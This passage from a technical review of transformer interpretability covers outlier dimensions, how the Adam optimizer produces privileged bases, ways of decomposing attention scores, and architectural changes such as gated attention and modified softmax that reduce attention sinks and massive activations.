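In GPT-2, a single dimension performs almost as well as the full hidden state. But results for the same model can vary widely between tasks. Using one dimension didn't reduce Pythia-410M's accuracy on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence contains the answer to a question, but reduced it from 71.9 to 47.7 percent on RTE, a small entailment test. That is worse than guessing. In BERT, the dimension with the largest variance did poorly on QNLI, while the one with the fifth-largest variance came within 0.6 percent of the full model.

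These results count against simply discarding outlier dimensions. According to Rudman and colleagues, Timkey and van Schijndel had claimed that these dimensions contribute little to a model's decisions and that removing them brings similarity scores closer to human judgments. Both groups may be right about what they measured, because a dimension can distort similarity scores and still contain the answer to a particular task.

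Rudman and colleagues conclude that the value in a single outlier dimension drives the model's decisions. Their experiment shows that the answer can be read from that dimension, but they did not test whether changing it alters those decisions. Fine-tuning can place the same answer in many dimensions at once, so the model may not depend on this one. Kovaleva and colleagues' result before fine-tuning also suggests that BERT can do most tasks without its two outlier dimensions if given the chance to adapt.

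### Why single coordinates stand out

A preference for frequent words needs a direction in the hidden state, but the task doesn't require that direction to align with one or a few coordinates. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, explain why such alignment is puzzling. Every block reads the hidden state through one learned matrix and writes to it through another. If we rotated all the hidden states and adjusted these matrices to match, the model would compute the same function. An important direction should therefore usually be spread over all coordinates. A value of 100 in one of 4,096 dimensions would become about 100/√4096, or 1.6, in each.

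Elhage and colleagues measured the concentration with kurtosis, computed over the coordinates of one hidden state:

```
kurtosis = mean of (x − μ)⁴ / ( mean of (x − μ)² )²
```

The kurtosis of the hidden-state values is about 3 if they follow a normal distribution, as they should when important directions have no special relation to the coordinates, and much larger if a few values are extreme. In a model with 200 million parameters, it was far above 3. After a random rotation of the same hidden states, it was almost exactly 3.

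LayerNorm was one possible cause of the outliers, since it has a separate scale for each dimension. But the outliers remained when Elhage and colleagues replaced it with a version that has a single scale for all dimensions. Rounding error was another possible cause, because computers lose precision when they add numbers of very different sizes. But rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss, so the model gained little from its particular coordinates.

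They then trained models with fixed random rotations between the hidden state and the blocks. In one model, all blocks shared the same rotation. Its hidden states had a kurtosis of about 3, but the outliers reappeared when the vectors were rotated back into the coordinates in which the blocks computed. In another model, every read and write had its own rotation, and the outliers almost vanished. Both models performed as well as one without rotations. The outliers thus arise when many blocks use the same coordinates during training, and the model can perform as well without these outliers.

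The remaining suspect was Adam, the optimizer that most developers use to train transformers. Plain gradient descent, usually called SGD, changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient g. Adam also divides by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients:

```
SGD:   change in θ_i  =  −η g_i
Adam:  change in θ_i  =  −η m_i / (√v_i + ε)
```

Here η is the learning rate, m_i is a running average of g_i, v_i is a running average of g_i², and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. On the first step, with Adam's usual correction for starting from zero, the ratio is the gradient's sign. If the gradient is (3, 4), SGD moves along (−3, −4), while Adam moves along (−1, −1). If we rotate the axes so that the same gradient becomes (5, 0), both move directly against it. Adam's path therefore depends on the coordinates, unlike SGD's. Elhage and colleagues blamed Adam only tentatively,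 because they had reached that explanation by ruling out others.

### Changing the optimizer

In *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, Caples and Neuhaus trained the same 12-million-parameter model on children's stories, once with Adam and once with SGD with momentum, which averages recent gradients but doesn't rescale each parameter separately. Kurtosis minus 3 rose above 100 with Adam and stayed at about 0 with SGD. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, which is why developers rarely use it for language models. Caples and Neuhaus don't establish exactly how Adam's dependence on coordinates produces outliers.

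Kaul and colleagues repeated the comparison on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also introduced OrthoAdam, which rotates the gradient with a fixed random matrix, computes Adam's step in the rotated coordinates and rotates the step back. All these runs used a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1, and normalization with a single scale for all dimensions.

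| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp (rescales each parameter, no momentum) | 70.5 | 302.2 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum, 8 times as long | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum, 8 times as long | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |

Only the two optimizers that rescale each parameter in the model's own coordinates produce strong outliers. Slow training doesn't explain why SGD lacks them, because OrthoAdam lacks them too and trains about as well as Adam.

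But the optimizer isn't the only cause. When Kaul and colleagues used OrthoAdam with a separate normalization scale for each dimension, as in Llama, kurtosis went back up to 380.9. Like Adam, these scales treat each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues had found that outliers still appear under Adam when the scales are removed, so the two results together suggest that preventing outliers requires changing both.

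Kaul and colleagues also measured the first token separately from the others, which tests whether its extreme values have the same cause as outlier dimensions in general.

| Change | GPT-2, first token | GPT-2, other tokens | Llama-style, first token | Llama-style, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 514.9 | 141.5 | 435.0 | 170.0 |
| Modified softmax | 175.4 | 144.2 | 208.2 | 181.2 |
| OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 435.8 | 169.5 |
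| Both | 10.1 | 7.3 | 4.2 | 6.9 |

In GPT-2, the modified softmax lowered kurtosis only at the first token, and OrthoAdam lowered it mainly at the others. This supports the researchers' claim that the phenomena are unrelated and need separate remedies. The results from their Llama-style model don't fit that claim, because OrthoAdam alone changed nothing there and the outliers at ordinary tokens disappeared only with both changes.

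Training choices also affect the size of the outliers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) cites evidence that stronger regularization, which penalizes large weights, makes the outliers smaller. *S2D* (2026) cites a study in which making Adam less adaptive had the same effect. It treats the extreme sizes as side effects of training and the directions as meaningful.

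This distinction reconciles the optimizer account with the frequency findings. Because word frequencies are skewed, representing how common tokens are is useful to a model, and Adam makes it likely that a few coordinates will do so. Recent work on frequency looks for directions instead of coordinates. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) estimates a direction in the final hidden state that represents overall token frequencies. *Your UnEmbedding Matrix is Secretly a Feature Lens for Text Embeddings* (2026) finds that removing certain directions of the output matrix changes the logits of frequent tokens much more than those of rare ones. If the account is right, a model trained with OrthoAdam should still favor common words. Zeroing a few dozen coordinates should barely affect that preference, but removing the direction that represents frequency should weaken it.

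## Which dimensions produce an attention score

Ran-Milo and colleagues could link GPT-2's attention sink to three hidden dimensions because an attention score is a sum of terms, and the largest terms show which dimensions produced the score. However, there are several ways to write the sum, and not all of them give meaningful terms.

### Splitting a score over coordinates and hidden dimensions

A score is the dot product of a query and a key, divided by √d_head. Each coordinate of the two vectors supplies one term:

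```
score_ij = ( q_i1 · k_j1 + q_i2 · k_j2 + … ) / √d_head
```

In GPT-2 small, a head has 64 such terms. In a smaller head with two coordinates, a query of (4, 1) and a key of (5, −1) give a score of 20 − 1 = 19 before the division. The first coordinate contributes the 20, so it largely determines the score.

The query and key are themselves computed from hidden states, so the same score also splits over hidden dimensions. If x_i and x_j are the normalized hidden states, written as rows, then q_i = x_i W_Q and k_j = x_j W_K, and

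```
q_i · k_j  =  x_i W_Q W_Kᵀ x_jᵀ  =  Σ_a Σ_b  x_ia · Ω_ab · x_jb,     with Ω = W_Q W_Kᵀ
```

Each term belongs to a pair of dimensions, a at the receiving position and b at the supplying one. GPT-2 small has 768 × 768 pairs, or about 590,000. Suppose that the hidden states in the example have three dimensions, with x_i = (1, 2, 1) and x_j = (1, 1, 2), and that the learned matrices are

```
W_Q = | 2  0 |      W_K = | 1   0 |
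      | 1  0 |            | 0  −1 |
      | 0  1 |            | 2   0 |
```

These give the query and key above, and the 19 splits as follows.

| Receiving token | Supplying token, dimension 1 | Dimension 2 | Dimension 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dimension 1 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Dimension 2 | 2 | 0 | 8 |
| Dimension 3 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

Dimension 3 of the supplying token accounts for 16 of the 19.

GPT-2 also adds learned constants to its queries and keys. Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, write out the four terms that result:

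```
(x_i W_Q + b_Q) · (x_j W_K + b_K)  =  x_i Ω x_jᵀ  +  x_i W_Q · b_K  +  b_Q · x_j W_K  +  b_Q · b_K
```

The second and fourth terms don't contain x_j, so for a given query they add the same amount to every token's score and cancel in the softmax. The third is the query-bias term that strengthens GPT-2's sink.

A large term can be just as irrelevant without a bias. If another token in the example has the key (5, 2), its score is 22. The first coordinate contributes 20 to both tokens' scores, so the difference between them comes entirely from the second coordinate. After division by √2, this difference gives the token with key (5, 2) about eight times as much weight. Explaining why a head attends to one token therefore requires comparing its terms with those of the other tokens.

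### Why a coordinate inside a head has no fixed meaning

If we turn the query and the key in the example by 45 degrees, they become (2.12, 3.54) and (4.24, 2.83). The two terms are now 9 and 10, so the score is still 19, but no single coordinate dominates it.

This works for any rotation R. Multiplying a rotation by its transpose gives the identity matrix, so

```
(W_Q R)(W_K R)ᵀ  =  W_Q R Rᵀ W_Kᵀ  =  W_Q W_Kᵀ
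```

Rotating a head's query and key matrices in the same way leaves its attention weights unchanged for every text. So does doubling a coordinate in all queries and halving it in all keys. Saying that coordinate 17 of a head detects names therefore means little without further evidence.

Neither change affects the split over hidden dimensions, because Ω stays the same. Hidden dimensions are not completely fixed either, but all blocks share them, and training with Adam makes some of them stand out.

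### Dimension 447 in GPT-2

The first token in GPT-2 small has a value of about 3,000 in dimension 447, which LayerNorm shrinks by a factor of roughly 100. This dimension's part of the first token's score is

```
x_447 · ( q_i · w_447 )
```

where x_447 is the normalized value and w_447 is the row of W_K for this dimension. The row has 64 entries, so the effect of one hidden dimension spreads over all the coordinates of the head. Here the freedom to rotate is useful. Turning the head's coordinates until w_447 lies along the first one leaves the scores unchanged and puts the whole effect in one place. On a short prompt and a longer one, nearly every query from layer 4 onwards then had a positive first coordinate. A large positive value in dimension 447 therefore raises the first token's score at almost every position, whatever the word there. The queries probably agree so well because the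 hidden states at different positions are already similar, often with a cosine above 0.5.

Changing the value confirms this. On the short prompt, increasing it slightly raised attention to the first token in 99.9 percent of cases across all heads and positions in layers 4 to 11. Decreasing it had the opposite effect. The value was changed after normalization because LayerNorm subtracts the mean, so an earlier change would have shifted every other dimension too.

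Head 0 of layer 7 is only an apparent exception. Most of its queries have a negative dot product with the first token's complete key, but only because of the key bias, which lowers every token's score equally. Later tokens have longer keys, but these mostly point away from the queries, so the first token can still have the highest score.

Increasing a dimension slightly shows the direction of its effect on attention, but not how much attention depends on it. When Ran-Milo and colleagues removed the parts of W_K for dimension 447 and two other dimensions, GPT-2's sink weakened but survived, so dimension 447 can't account for all of it.

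### Rotary encoding and pairs of coordinates

Most current models use rotary position encoding (RoPE), which limits how far one can rotate a head. RoPE groups the coordinates of queries and keys into pairs and turns each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. Every pair has its own speed. For two tokens n positions apart, pair p adds

```
‖q_p‖ · ‖k_p‖ · cos( φ_p + n θ_p )
```

to the dot product, where ‖q_p‖ and ‖k_p‖ are the lengths of the pair in the query and the key, φ_p is the angle between them before RoPE, and θ_p is the angle per token. The fastest pair usually turns by one radian per token, so it completes a circle in about six tokens. The slowest pairs don't complete one within the longest text the model can read.

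The pairs are meaningful because mixing coordinates from a fast pair with those from a slow one would change how the score depends on distance. The two coordinates *within* a pair are still arbitrary, since rotating the query's pair and the key's pair by the same angle doesn't change the score.

In *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, Jonasson (2025) looked for unusually long dimension pairs in Phi-1, Llama-2-7B and DeepSeek-V2-Lite. Pairs that turn by less than a full circle over the model's context length made up 28 to 31 percent of all pairs, but 92 to 97 percent of the key pairs with an average length above 6.

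In one head of Phi-1, the longest pair, number 12, contributed about −35 to the dot product at distance zero, the largest contribution in magnitude of any pair. Leaving it out of the sum for an average query and key raised the scores of the nearest 50 tokens about equally, which would barely affect the softmax output. But at longer distances, pair 12 cancelled peaks that the faster pairs produce when their rotations repeat. Without it, the head would attend to distant tokens at certain intervals.

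The same pair also separated the head's sinks from the other tokens. Of more than 800 tokens, only the end-of-text marker at the start and the first line break had keys that made the pair's contribution to the score positive. *Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Llama 3, where queries and keys form tight clusters pointing in opposite directions and most dot products are negative. A token can then become a sink simply because its key lies outside the cluster. As texts get longer, RoPE's rotations spread the clusters until they overlap, which makes this arrangement less reliable.

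### Large values in queries and keys

Jin, Mei and colleagues (2025) examined what such large values do for the model in *Massive Values in Self-Attention Modules are the Key to Contextual Knowledge Understanding*. For each query or key coordinate, they treated its values across all the tokens of a text as a vector and measured that vector's length. They called a coordinate massive if this length was more than five times the head's average. These massive values are separate from the massive activations in the hidden state.

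In Llama, Gemma, Qwen and other models with RoPE, the massive values in queries and keys clustered at similar coordinates in different heads, starting in the first layer. Value vectors didn't show this pattern, and neither did the queries and keys of GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT, which don't use RoPE. The rotation argument offers an explanation, since RoPE never acts on value vectors, and without RoPE the score calculation treats all coordinates the same way.

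Jin and colleagues then disrupted the massive values only while the model processed the prompt. For each token and head, they replaced the largest entry with the average of all entries. The table gives accuracy in percent before and after this change. The first three tasks require information from the prompt, and the last three test facts learned in training.

| Task | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
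|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 81.3 → 15.1 | 76.9 → 4.0 | 86.6 → 16.1 |
| Find a number in up to 128 tokens of filler | 100 → 2.0 | 100 → 9.0 | 100 → 9.0 |
| Sentiment of movie reviews (IMDB) | 94.7 → 1.8 | 95.4 → 11.0 | 96.8 → 6.5 |
| Which country a city is in | 99.7 → 76.4 | 99.4 → 88.2 | 97.7 → 81.5 |
| Facts about sports | 91.0 → 73.5 | 95.0 → 74.5 | 95.0 → 74.0 |
| Facts about art | 84.0 → 68.0 | 93.5 → 64.0 | 96.0 → 69.5 |

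Replacing the smallest entries instead changed accuracy by less than 3 points on every task.

The contrast is smaller than it looks, because the factual questions have only two answers, so guessing would score about 50 percent. Llama lost about two thirds of its margin over chance on art and less than a quarter on cities. On GSM8K, where guessing hardly helps, it lost 95 percent of its score.

The sentiment task also has two answers, yet accuracy fell far below 50 percent, so the models can't have been guessing between "positive" and "negative". In the published examples, Gemma chatted about making a film and Llama continued the review. The disrupted models were apparently no longer following the instruction, which is a broader failure to use the prompt than misreading the review.

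Another experiment supports the distinction more directly. Jin and colleagues gave the models a prompt stating that New York had become a city in the United Kingdom, then asked whether it was still in the United States. When the real-world answer was counted as correct, the intact models scored about 50 percent and the disrupted models scored clearly higher. This is consistent with disruption making the models rely on stored facts rather than the prompt.

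It is less clear that the massive values carry information from the prompt, as Jin and colleagues conclude in arguing that they encode meaning more than position. The experiment replaced these values with the average of all entries rather than each coordinate's usual value, which removed any constant along with the variation. Replacing them with zero had a similar effect, reducing Llama's GSM8K score to 1.6 percent. Jonasson's analysis suggests that much of what the massive values contribute is a stable offset that suppresses distant tokens and selects sinks, and losing that offset could also stop a model from using its prompt. Replacing each value with its own average over many texts would help distinguish the two explanations, as it did for massive activations.

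The control is also weak, since replacing a tiny entry with an average barely changes the score. A better control would alter ordinary coordinates enough to change the scores as much as replacing the large values does. Jonasson independently found the large values in the slow pairs but didn't test their effect on tasks, so only this study appears to support the distinction between context and stored facts.

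### Directions taken from the head's own weights

A head may respond to a direction that combines many hidden dimensions, and a table of 590,000 pairs would hide it. Singular value decomposition finds such directions in Ω itself:

```
Ω = Σ_k σ_k u_kᵀ v_k          x_i Ω x_jᵀ  =  Σ_k (x_i · u_k) · σ_k · (v_k · x_j)
```

Each term compares the receiving token with one direction, u_k, and the supplying token with another, v_k, and σ_k sets the strength of the connection. All the u_k are at right angles to one another, as are all the v_k. The earlier example has two terms, 20 and −1, the same as in the first split, but rotating the head doesn't change these terms.

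Franco and Crovella applied this to GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences about two people. For example, if Mary and John have gone shopping and John gives a drink to someone, the model should complete the sentence with "Mary". For each attended token, they discarded the largest set of terms that added up to zero or less. Usually 20 or fewer of the 64 terms remained, and often only two or three. A head that attends to the previous token used mainly one term. A head that detects repeated tokens used many, which makes sense because it has to compare everything about the two tokens.

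Their rule would leave few terms even if the terms were random, because it discards all the negative terms and the small positive ones that cancel them. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) includes a control for this. In Pythia-160M, the scores became concentrated in fewer terms as training progressed. This trend disappeared when the researchers rotated the singular vectors at random but kept their strengths, σ_k. The largest terms often belonged to some of the weakest connections, so the concentration isn't simply due to a few large σ_k.

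These directions also affect predictions. Franco and Crovella removed only the part of an earlier head's output that lay along the directions a later head was using. This usually changed the length of the hidden state by less than 1 percent, but for almost every connection tested, it lowered the probability of "Mary" relative to "John". Doubling the same part raised that relative probability.

Franco and colleagues use a small trained model to explain why singular vectors might match meaningful features. If a head should attend whenever the receiving token has feature A and the supplying token has feature B, training aligns the singular vector u with A and v with B. The match is exact when the features are spread evenly in all directions and approximate otherwise. The researchers didn't observe features directly in language models, where some singular vectors may instead follow a direction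 that most tokens share. A head also has only as many singular vectors as coordinates, so if it responds to more features than that, it can't have a separate singular vector for each.

A singular vector also has no built-in interpretation. *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) instead starts with a chosen property and isolates the part of the query-key interaction that depends on the two tokens matching in that property. The resulting directions have a known meaning, but the method only finds directions for properties that a researcher has thought of.

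### Learned features and the reasons a head attends

Researchers at Anthropic split scores with sparse autoencoders. These are networks trained to reconstruct each hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers label each direction, or feature, by looking at the texts in which it is active. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, substitute these sums for the two hidden states in the score:

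```
q_i · k_j  =  Σ_a Σ_b  f_a(i) · f_b(j) · ( e_a Ω e_bᵀ )  +  terms with biases and errors
```

Here e_a is the direction of feature a, and f_a(i) is its strength at position i. A term is large if one feature is active at the receiving token, another is active at the supplying token, and the head's weights connect the two.

Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". An attention map shows only that some heads at the second "Aunt" attend to "Sally". The feature terms show that they do so because they respond to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. An earlier group of heads had moved information about the first "Aunt" to the position of "Sally", as in an induction head. When Kamath and colleagues removed the aunt-or-uncle features from the keys at "Sally", the model predicted generic aunt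 names instead.

They had to do this in 3 to 10 percent of all heads, probably because other heads compensated. When they froze the attention of the remaining heads, fewer than half as many were enough.

Kamath and colleagues also studied how the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. They had expected the model to work out the banana's color first and then compare it with the stated one, but found no clear evidence of this. Instead, some heads attend from the color to "banana" when the two match, and others do so when they don't. The yellow-banana term in the attention score is positive in the first group and negative in the second. Swapping a "yellow" feature for a "red" one in the queries of these heads changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also seemed to check whether 18 + 5 = 23.

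The method explains a token's score, not the weight the softmax computes from it. A head may attend to "Sally" partly because negative terms lower the scores of other names, and Kamath and colleagues can find such terms only by inspecting the other positions by hand. Franco and colleagues address this by decomposing the difference between a token's score and the average score of the others. This removes everything the tokens have in common, but the average can still hide a single other token with a high score.

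With RoPE, the score also depends on the distance between tokens, and this information isn't in the hidden states that the autoencoder describes. If a text mentions two aunts, the features alone may not explain why a head gives the more recent one a higher score.

The autoencoder also leaves an error, the part of the hidden state that its features don't capture. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found heads that attend to the option with "correct answer" features. This explained why the heads attended to that option, but they couldn't fully trace how the features arose on "1945" because error terms obscured the contributions from other tokens.

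## Models designed to avoid sinks and massive activations

Researchers test explanations for sinks and massive activations by changing the architecture and training a new model. If a sink is a way for a head to add almost nothing, a model that can do this more directly shouldn't need one. Ablation shows what a trained model depends on, but not why training made it depend on that. For example, Ran-Milo and colleagues weakened GPT-2's sink by removing the query biases, yet models trained without such biases also form sinks.

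### Attention weights that sum to less than 1

Several designs add a term E to the denominator of the softmax:

```
α_j = exp(s_j) / ( E + Σ_n exp(s_n) )
```

Here s_j is the attention score of token j. The attention weights on the tokens in the text sum to less than 1.

| Design | E | What the head adds for the remaining share |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 0 | no remaining share |
| Added 1 | 1 | nothing |
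| Learned sink term | exp(b), with b learned for each head | nothing |
| Extra key and value | exp(q · k′ / √d_head), with k′ learned for each head | a learned vector v′ |

If three tokens all have a score of −3, so that none of them matches the query, the ordinary softmax still gives each a weight of 0.33. Adding 1 to the denominator reduces each weight to 0.05 / (1 + 0.15), or about 0.04, so the weights sum to only 0.13 instead of 1. When a token does match, the weights change little. For "The cat sat", they go from 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 to 0.76, 0.14 and 0.05.

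Kaul and colleagues trained two GPT-2 models that differed only in this added 1. It reduced the first token's share of attention from 46 to 4 percent without hurting performance. They also tested why the sink forms on the first token. When they removed the causal mask among the first ten tokens of an ordinary model, so that they could all attend to one another, the fifth token became the sink. This supports the view that the softmax makes a sink necessary and the mask helps determine which token becomes the sink.

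The added 1 reduced the extreme values but did not eliminate them. In a model with 130 million parameters, the largest activation at the first token, averaged over layers, fell from 7,018 to 1,134. Massive activations also remained in the earlier GPT-2 experiment, which used an extra key and value, both fixed at zero. The two designs are mathematically the same, since a key of zero always has a score of 0 and so adds exp(0) = 1 to the softmax denominator.

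With 1,000 tokens at a score of −3, the added 1 receives only 2 percent of the weight. A learned b can raise that share, for example to 95 percent when b = 6.85. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that each head in these open-weight models has a learned bias in the softmax denominator, which lets the head attend to no token. This may be especially useful because alternate layers in these models attend only to a window of 128 tokens, where most positions can't reach the first token.

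The extra key and value do more, because the share they receive depends directly on the query and because v′ can add a constant vector. GPT-2 models with this design had no massive activations, as An and colleagues also found, but GPT-2 still developed them when researchers placed an extra sink token before every text. Extreme values are necessary to keep that token's key nearly constant, whereas a learned k′ is constant from the start.

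Register tokens are the vision-model equivalent of that additional token. Darcet and colleagues proposed them in 2023, after finding that vision transformers used some redundant image patches to collect attention. Registers are learned vectors that are added to the input alongside the patches and don't represent any part of the image. In the largest DINOv2 model with four registers, the massive activations moved from the patches to one of the registers. Registers could in principle collect information about each image, but the models didn't need this information for classification. When researchers replaced all the registers after every layer with their averages over 10,000 images, accuracy on ImageNet stayed within 0.2 points of the original in all four model sizes.

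### Exact zeros and gates

Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023), in *Quantizable Transformers*, start from another property of the softmax, which is that its weights are never exactly zero. A head that wants almost no weight on ordinary tokens needs a large gap between scores, and the gradient keeps pushing that gap wider. They argue that this is what makes outliers grow during training. Their clipped softmax stretches the weights slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

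```
clipped weight = clip( (ζ − γ) · α + γ,  0, 1 )
```

With ζ = 1 and γ = −0.03, a weight α becomes 1.03α − 0.03, or zero if that is negative, so any weight below about 0.029 becomes zero. In a text of 128 tokens, a head that spreads its attention evenly gives each token a weight of about 0.008. These weights all become zero, so the head can output exactly zero without a sink.

In BERT, this setting reduced the largest value in the attention outputs from 735 to about 20. With γ = −0.003 it was still 688, presumably because the cutoff was then below the weight each token would get if attention were spread evenly. Raising ζ above 1, which allows weights of exactly 1, had no clear benefit. The results therefore support the claim that heads need a way to produce weights of exactly 0.

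Their other design leaves the softmax alone and multiplies each head's output by a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that a small network computes from the hidden state at the receiving position:

```
head output = sigmoid(G(x)) · Σ_j α_j v_j
```

A gate near zero makes the head's output at that position close to zero, whatever its attention weights are. The table compares the two designs, with the largest values in the attention outputs shown in brackets.

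| Model | Ordinary | Clipped softmax | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 (735) | 4.39 (21.5) | 4.45 (39.2) |
| OPT-125M, perplexity | 15.84 (340) | 16.29 (63.2) | 15.55 (8.7) |
| Vision transformer, accuracy in % | 80.75 (359) | 80.89 (73.7) | 81.01 (79.8) |

Clipping worked poorly in OPT, the only one of the three models with a causal mask. Perplexity rose, and kurtosis rose from 1,778 to 19,728. Bondarenko and colleagues have no explanation for this. It may be because early positions can attend to only a few tokens, so even equal attention weights stay above the cutoff and the head can't output zero.

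### What a gate has to depend on

Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested gates at a larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, using models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active for each token. The general formula is Y′ = Y ⊙ σ(XW), where Y is the quantity to be gated, X is the normalized hidden state and W is a learned matrix. Activation sizes in the table are the largest value in each layer, averaged over layers.

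| Gate | Perplexity | Attention to first token, % | Activation size |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.026 | 46.7 | 1,053 |
| On head outputs, one per dimension | 5.761 | 4.8 | 94 |
| On head outputs, one per head | 5.792 | 7.3 | 98 |
| On value vectors | 5.820 | 29.7 | 125 |
| On head outputs, learned but the same for every input | 5.917 | 36.4 | 471 |
| On head outputs, never below 0.5 | 5.900 | 45.1 | 892 |

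The gates that nearly eliminated the sink can approach zero, and their values depend on the position receiving the information. A gate on the value vectors depends only on the token that supplies the information. It can shorten that token's vector for all queries, but it can't switch a head off at one position and leave it on at the next. Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, but by their figures that token's share fell by more than a third. The first token still received 29.7 percent of the attention even though the activations were so small, which shows that a sink doesn't require massive activations.

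Sun and colleagues repeated the comparison in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* with 7-billion-parameter models. Without a gate, 46.0 percent of heads had a sink. Gates computed from the current hidden state lowered this to 4.5 percent with one gate per dimension and 6.4 percent with one per head. With a single gate for all heads at a position, 31.2 percent of heads still had a sink, which makes sense if each head needs to switch off separately. The share was 41 to 44 percent with gates that were fixed or depended only on the position, and 31.1 percent with gates computed from the original token vector.

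These results are good evidence for the scaling account of sinks. A fixed gate weakens a head by the same amount for every query, so it can't replace a sink whose share of attention changes with the query. The results fit less well with the idea that models need sinks to store information, since perplexity was no worse without them.

Gated models probably predict better for reasons beyond removing the sink. In Qiu and colleagues' table, a model whose gate never fell below 0.5 kept almost the whole sink and still achieved nearly half of the best gate's improvement in perplexity. They attribute part of the gain to the non-linear step that a gate inserts between two linear maps, W_V and W_O. Extra parameters explain little of the gain, since a model with one gate per head, which added only 1.6 million parameters, outperformed a model with 400 million more parameters in its feed-forward blocks.

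The gate helped much more after Qiu and colleagues stretched the position encoding to handle longer texts. At 32,000 tokens, the length used in training, the ordinary model scored 79.5 on a long-context benchmark and the gated model scored 79.8. After the stretching, the ordinary model scored 31.7 at 128,000 tokens and the gated model scored 58.8. The researchers hypothesize that the sink in the ordinary model doesn't adapt to the new encoding.

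### Sinks without massive activations, and the reverse

Sun and colleagues also changed normalization, head size and the positions used for training, one at a time. The table gives the main results for their 7-billion-parameter models.

| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio, % | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 46.0 | 3,818 |
| Extra RMSNorm on each block's output | 9.8 | 44.7 | 520 |
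| Extra RMSNorm, with input normalization only on queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0 | 92 |
| Tanh-based function in place of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0 | 153 |
| Gate per dimension | 10.0 | 4.5 | 202 |
| Head size 8 instead of 128 | 11.3 | 4.1 | 291 |
| Head size 8, with 512 heads instead of 32 | 10.7 | 11.0 | 1,205 |
| Training loss only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0 | 38,470 |
| Training loss only at positions 2,048 to 4,096 | 10.6 | 1.2 | 7,193 |

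Normalizing a block's output before adding it to the residual stream limits how much the block can contribute. In a model with 4,096 dimensions, each block can then add at most √4096, or 64, to any dimension, ignoring the learned scale, so extreme values can build up only over many blocks. Applying the input normalization only to queries and keys reduced the largest activation further, to 92, and 42.0 percent of heads still had a sink.

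The tanh-based function squashes each number separately, so an enormous value can't make different tokens nearly alike, as it can with RMSNorm. The model with this function had small activations and more sinks than the baseline. Sun and colleagues report that it still used the first token as a stable reference point, through another mechanism. Massive activations are therefore one way to form a sink, and models learn it when normalization makes it easy.

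A smaller share of heads had sinks when the heads were small. Sun and colleagues attribute this to geometry, since a key with only eight numbers leaves little room to separate the sink's key from the others. But the model with 32 heads of size 8 also had a sixteenth of the baseline's total attention capacity, and its perplexity was clearly worse. A model with 512 heads of size 8 matched the baseline's total capacity and still had a sink ratio of only 11.0 percent, which supports the explanation. However, that is about 56 heads per layer, compared with about 15 in the baseline, so more heads had sinks even though their share was smaller.

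Sun and colleagues also reduced sinks without reducing massive activations, by computing the training loss only from position 1,024 onwards. The sink ratio fell to 13.0 percent while the largest activation rose tenfold, and perplexity matched the baseline. Because this model never had to predict from a short context, they conclude that sinks mainly help a model predict from nearby text.

However, the change also frees the first 1,024 positions for other uses, besides removing short contexts, because the model no longer has to predict anything there. The model could spread a sink over many early tokens, each receiving too little attention to be counted as a sink. Training also puts less pressure on the model to keep the first token's values small enough to cancel, because no prediction at that position depends on them. Models trained on texts of at most 256 tokens had sinks in 42.1 percent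 of heads, so the maximum length alone made little difference.

Ordinary training choices also change the sink ratio. It varied from 18.6 to 51.5 percent across a range of learning rates, and doubling the training data raised it to 63.3 percent while halving the largest activation. Normalizing queries and keys lowered the ratio from 46.0 to 42.0 percent, which is small compared with this variation. Adding a gate lowered it to 4.5 percent, far below the lowest value in the learning-rate tests.

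### Open models and hybrid attention

Some of these designs have reached widely available models. Besides gpt-oss with its learned sink terms, examples include Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models, which gate the outputs of their full attention layers. Qwen3.5 is also a hybrid, in which only one layer in four uses softmax attention. The other three use linear attention, which replaces the growing store of keys and values with a summary S of fixed size:

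```
S_t = F_t S_(t−1) + k_tᵀ v_t,      output_t = q_t S_t
```

F_t controls how much of the old summary the layer keeps. The formula has no softmax, and no weights have to sum to 1. Hybrids therefore offer another test of whether models develop massive activations to serve softmax attention. If so, the extreme values should appear where the softmax layers are.

In *Massive Activations in Hybrid Linear Attention Large Language Models*, Su, Sun and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in five types of linear attention and two model sizes. In models with one softmax layer in every twelve, they followed the token that received the most attention and recorded its largest value after each layer. The value peaked just before a softmax layer in at least 99.4 percent of cases. When they trained models with a single softmax layer placed early, in the middle or late, the peak moved with it.

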